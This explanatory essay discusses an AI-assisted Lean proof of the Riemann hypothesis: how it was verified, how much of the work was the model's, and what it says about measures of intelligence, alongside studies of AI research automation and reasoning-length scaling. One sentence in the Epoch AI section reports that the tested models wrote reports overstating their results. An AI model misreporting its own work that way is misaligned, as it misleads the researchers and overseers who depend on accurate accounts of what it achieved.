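A five-page proof settled a question that experts had failed to answer for decades, so the length of a proof is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

### What mathematicians knew about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the best documented of the three. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers:

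ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges only when the real part of s is above 1, but a standard method extends the function to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2.

The position of the zeros determines how evenly the primes are spread. Go through the numbers up to X, and for every power of a prime p, add ln p. Up to 10, the prime 2 contributes three times (for 2, 4 and 8), 3 contributes twice, and 5 and 7 once each, for a total of 7.83. This total, ψ(X), is always fairly close to X. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every X from 74 upwards

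|ψ(X) − X| < √X × (ln X)² / 8π

At a trillion, for example, the difference is at most about 30 million, or 0.003 per cent.

Mathematicians had long ago proved a similar statement about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In one such proof, Sergei Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of points on a curve. He constructed a function that has a zero repeated m times at each point. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so the curve has at most d/m points. If d is 1,050 and m is 10, the limit is 105 points.

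The multiplicity makes the limit tight, and mathematicians can recognise multiplicity by taking derivatives. For instance, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at 3. But a whole number has no derivative, so nobody could simply repeat Stepanov's argument for the ordinary primes.

Some relevant results were only weeks old. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay away from the edge of the region where they can occur. Experts had already worked through that proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's timeline, which starts on 6 October with an announcement by OpenAI about Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November with the full result. So the starting context included discoveries by other AI systems as well as 167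 years of human work.

### What Claude added

In an account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas, one of them new, that worked in a toy version of the problem. He found the right setting for the real problem, and from there "Claude far outpaced me".

Alpöge's example of Claude's contribution concerns the missing multiplicity. They were considering a chain of theta lifts, which are a known way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift in the chain would imitate multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, so a sum over the primes up to a million would use 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude made tens of such contributions.

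The ideas behind the results were mostly public. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Tao (2026) wrote that, on a first look, he thought the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. He described a fluid result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster in similar terms. In a September post, Tao (2026) credited the strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The new proof allowed a perfectly smooth outside force, whereas earlier work on similar equations had needed a somewhat rough one.

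Finding a proof takes more than strict deduction, even though every step in the finished proof is strictly deduced. Claude guessed √X by analogy and could test the guess only by working out the rest. Human mathematicians work the same way, and usually believe a result before they can prove it.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge released no ordinary paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which volunteers completed within a day:

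1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people ran the code, and it compiled without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which means the premises are unusually exact. Mathlib lacked some of the modern number theory the argument needs, so the code also includes proofs of the missing published theorems.

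This kind of check covers only the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper which found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof published with it. This problem couldn't arise with the Riemann proof because it had no written version.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which is over 200 times shorter than the original and also passed every check. People still understand little of it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it relies on the Lean code for thirteen statements that it leaves unproved.

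### How much of the work was the model's

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone. An exceptional mathematician guided Claude for months and chose the direction, so the proof measures what the two could do together. Marcus is probably right about this proof, since Alpöge says he led them to the right setting.

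It doesn't apply equally to the rest of the year's mathematics. Torres cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who compared Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. A prompt can still contain a lot of help, above all the choice of a problem with a reachable answer, but far less than months of expert advice.

Comparing deductive power also requires knowing how much computation was used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed this. The amount must have been large, since even at only ten tokens a line, writing out the first Lean version once would take 170 million tokens, about as much text as 1,300 novels, not counting the reasoning or failed attempts.

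### The proofs under each definition

The proofs are the strongest evidence so far that language models with a very large budget score highly on deductive power. The conclusions already followed from the axioms, but generations of mathematicians with the same axioms hadn't reached them. How highly the models score is harder to say, because that depends on all the questions they tried, and companies announce successes more readily than failures. If companies had tried thousands of open problems and published only the easy ones, the list of results would still look impressive.

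The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this doubt. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Other famous problems remain unsolved, including P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

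Chollet's formula gives almost no credit for the proofs, or for deduction in general, because it doesn't count running time. A short program could run every possible text through a proof checker until it found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the shorter Lean version has 40 characters a line, the program might have to try around 10^6,000,000 texts first. The achievement is finding a proof without that search.

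The test by Hendrycks and colleagues would not register the achievement for a different reason. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and deduction, so a model that settled the invariant subspace problem would gain no points for it.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the proofs count as success in some difficult environments, but breadth matters more. Buckmaster, whom De Toffoli and Duede quote, called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits the shock to the profession but understates the models' intelligence, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while models of the kind that proved these theorems can also write software and translate.

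Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as doing more with less. By that definition, a proof of 17 million lines would be weak evidence of intelligence at best. Cutting it to 76,000 lines in five days would be stronger evidence, although people also worked on that. A better test would be whether Claude can reuse the new idea in other areas of mathematics.

The proofs don't measure sample efficiency, because there were no observations to learn from. They also aren't evidence against Zahavy's argument that models can't invent new premises for physics, because the axioms stayed the same.

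Stored knowledge clearly helped. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Every specialist had access to that literature, but nobody could have read all of it, so the model and the specialists had different starting contexts even though the same premises were available to both. In Achille and Soatto's terms, knowing about theta lifts made the right first steps more probable and shortened the search. But the exchange-rate argument is inconclusive here, because no person had performed as well.

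A human manuscript that appeared on the same day allows a small comparison with more equal materials, because an expert and AI models had the same pages. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Another expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the post, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. The models were very fast, but we don't know which problems the expert had already found, and Mowshowitz notes that Masullo considered the draft far from ready.

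### Discoveries that need experiments

Patel's own example was medical, and a cure doesn't follow from the literature the way a theorem follows from axioms. A connection between two symptoms is a hypothesis that someone has to test, so results in mathematics answer only part of his question.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method of training AI systems as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The models had never seen the human method, but they could run experiments, at a cost of thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results.

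In one respect, this tests discovery more cleanly than the proofs do, because the answer wasn't in the models' weights. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task. They already had knowledge of the human method, so nobody can tell how much they would have found without it.

The comparison is hard on the models, though, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked out of everything human researchers had tried. Most researchers trying to improve training with a few thousand dollars would probably also fall well short of it. To judge whether 15 per cent is poor, we would need results from human researchers who had the same budget and hadn't seen the answer. The comparison also uses only one target, which is a small sample.

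Part of the gap may come from machine learning research lacking a quick, certain check. In mathematics, a model can quickly check whether a step is valid and discard it if it isn't, whereas a machine learning experiment takes hours, costs money and can give a misleading result by chance.

Claude also misjudged its own success. In an exchange that Mowshowitz describes, it put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05 per cent and called any figure above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. On reflection, it recognised that its biggest error was failing to ask why anyone would pose such a question, since the most likely reason was that a proof had already appeared. This is an abductive inference that many people would have made.

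### Larger models and the length of their reasoning

If models reach new results only with enormous budgets, it matters whether larger models need less reasoning for the same problem. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on five models from one family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They used four tasks whose answers follow strictly from the question:

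- adding up a list of numbers
- deciding whether a row of brackets is properly nested
- deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s
- finding the number at a given position in a list

The length n of the list or string ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 random problems at each length. Laber and colleagues stopped any answer after 75,000 tokens and counted it as wrong if the reasoning was unfinished, so they were in effect measuring deductive power at a fixed budget. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as problems got longer:

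p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the chance of success on the shortest problems, and p∞ is the chance on extremely long ones, where a model may only be guessing. ν measures capability, since a larger ν means performance falls more slowly as problems get longer.

For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If we set p₀ to 1 and p∞ to 0 for simplicity, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2 per cent of the time and the largest about 76 per cent. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so capability grew more slowly than model size.

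The models wrote more reasoning for longer problems. When looking up a number in a list, for example, they used between 43 and 48 per cent more tokens for a list twice as long. But for problems of the same length, the larger models' correct answers weren't consistently shorter than the smaller models'.

This makes the larger models much less efficient, measured in operations, on problems that the smaller models can also solve. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the largest model uses about 47 times as much computation as the smallest for an answer of the same length. The largest model's advantage is on problems that the smallest can't solve within the limit.

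But these tasks leave little room for ingenuity. Anyone who adds up 500 numbers has to deal with each of them, so a more intelligent system can't save many steps, whereas in a search for a proof one good idea can save millions. All five models had also learned to reason from the output of the same much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and may have copied its way of reasoning. Laber and colleagues suggest another reason: developers usually reward models for correct answers, not short ones. A family of models trained to reason briefly might therefore become more efficient with size, unlike this one.
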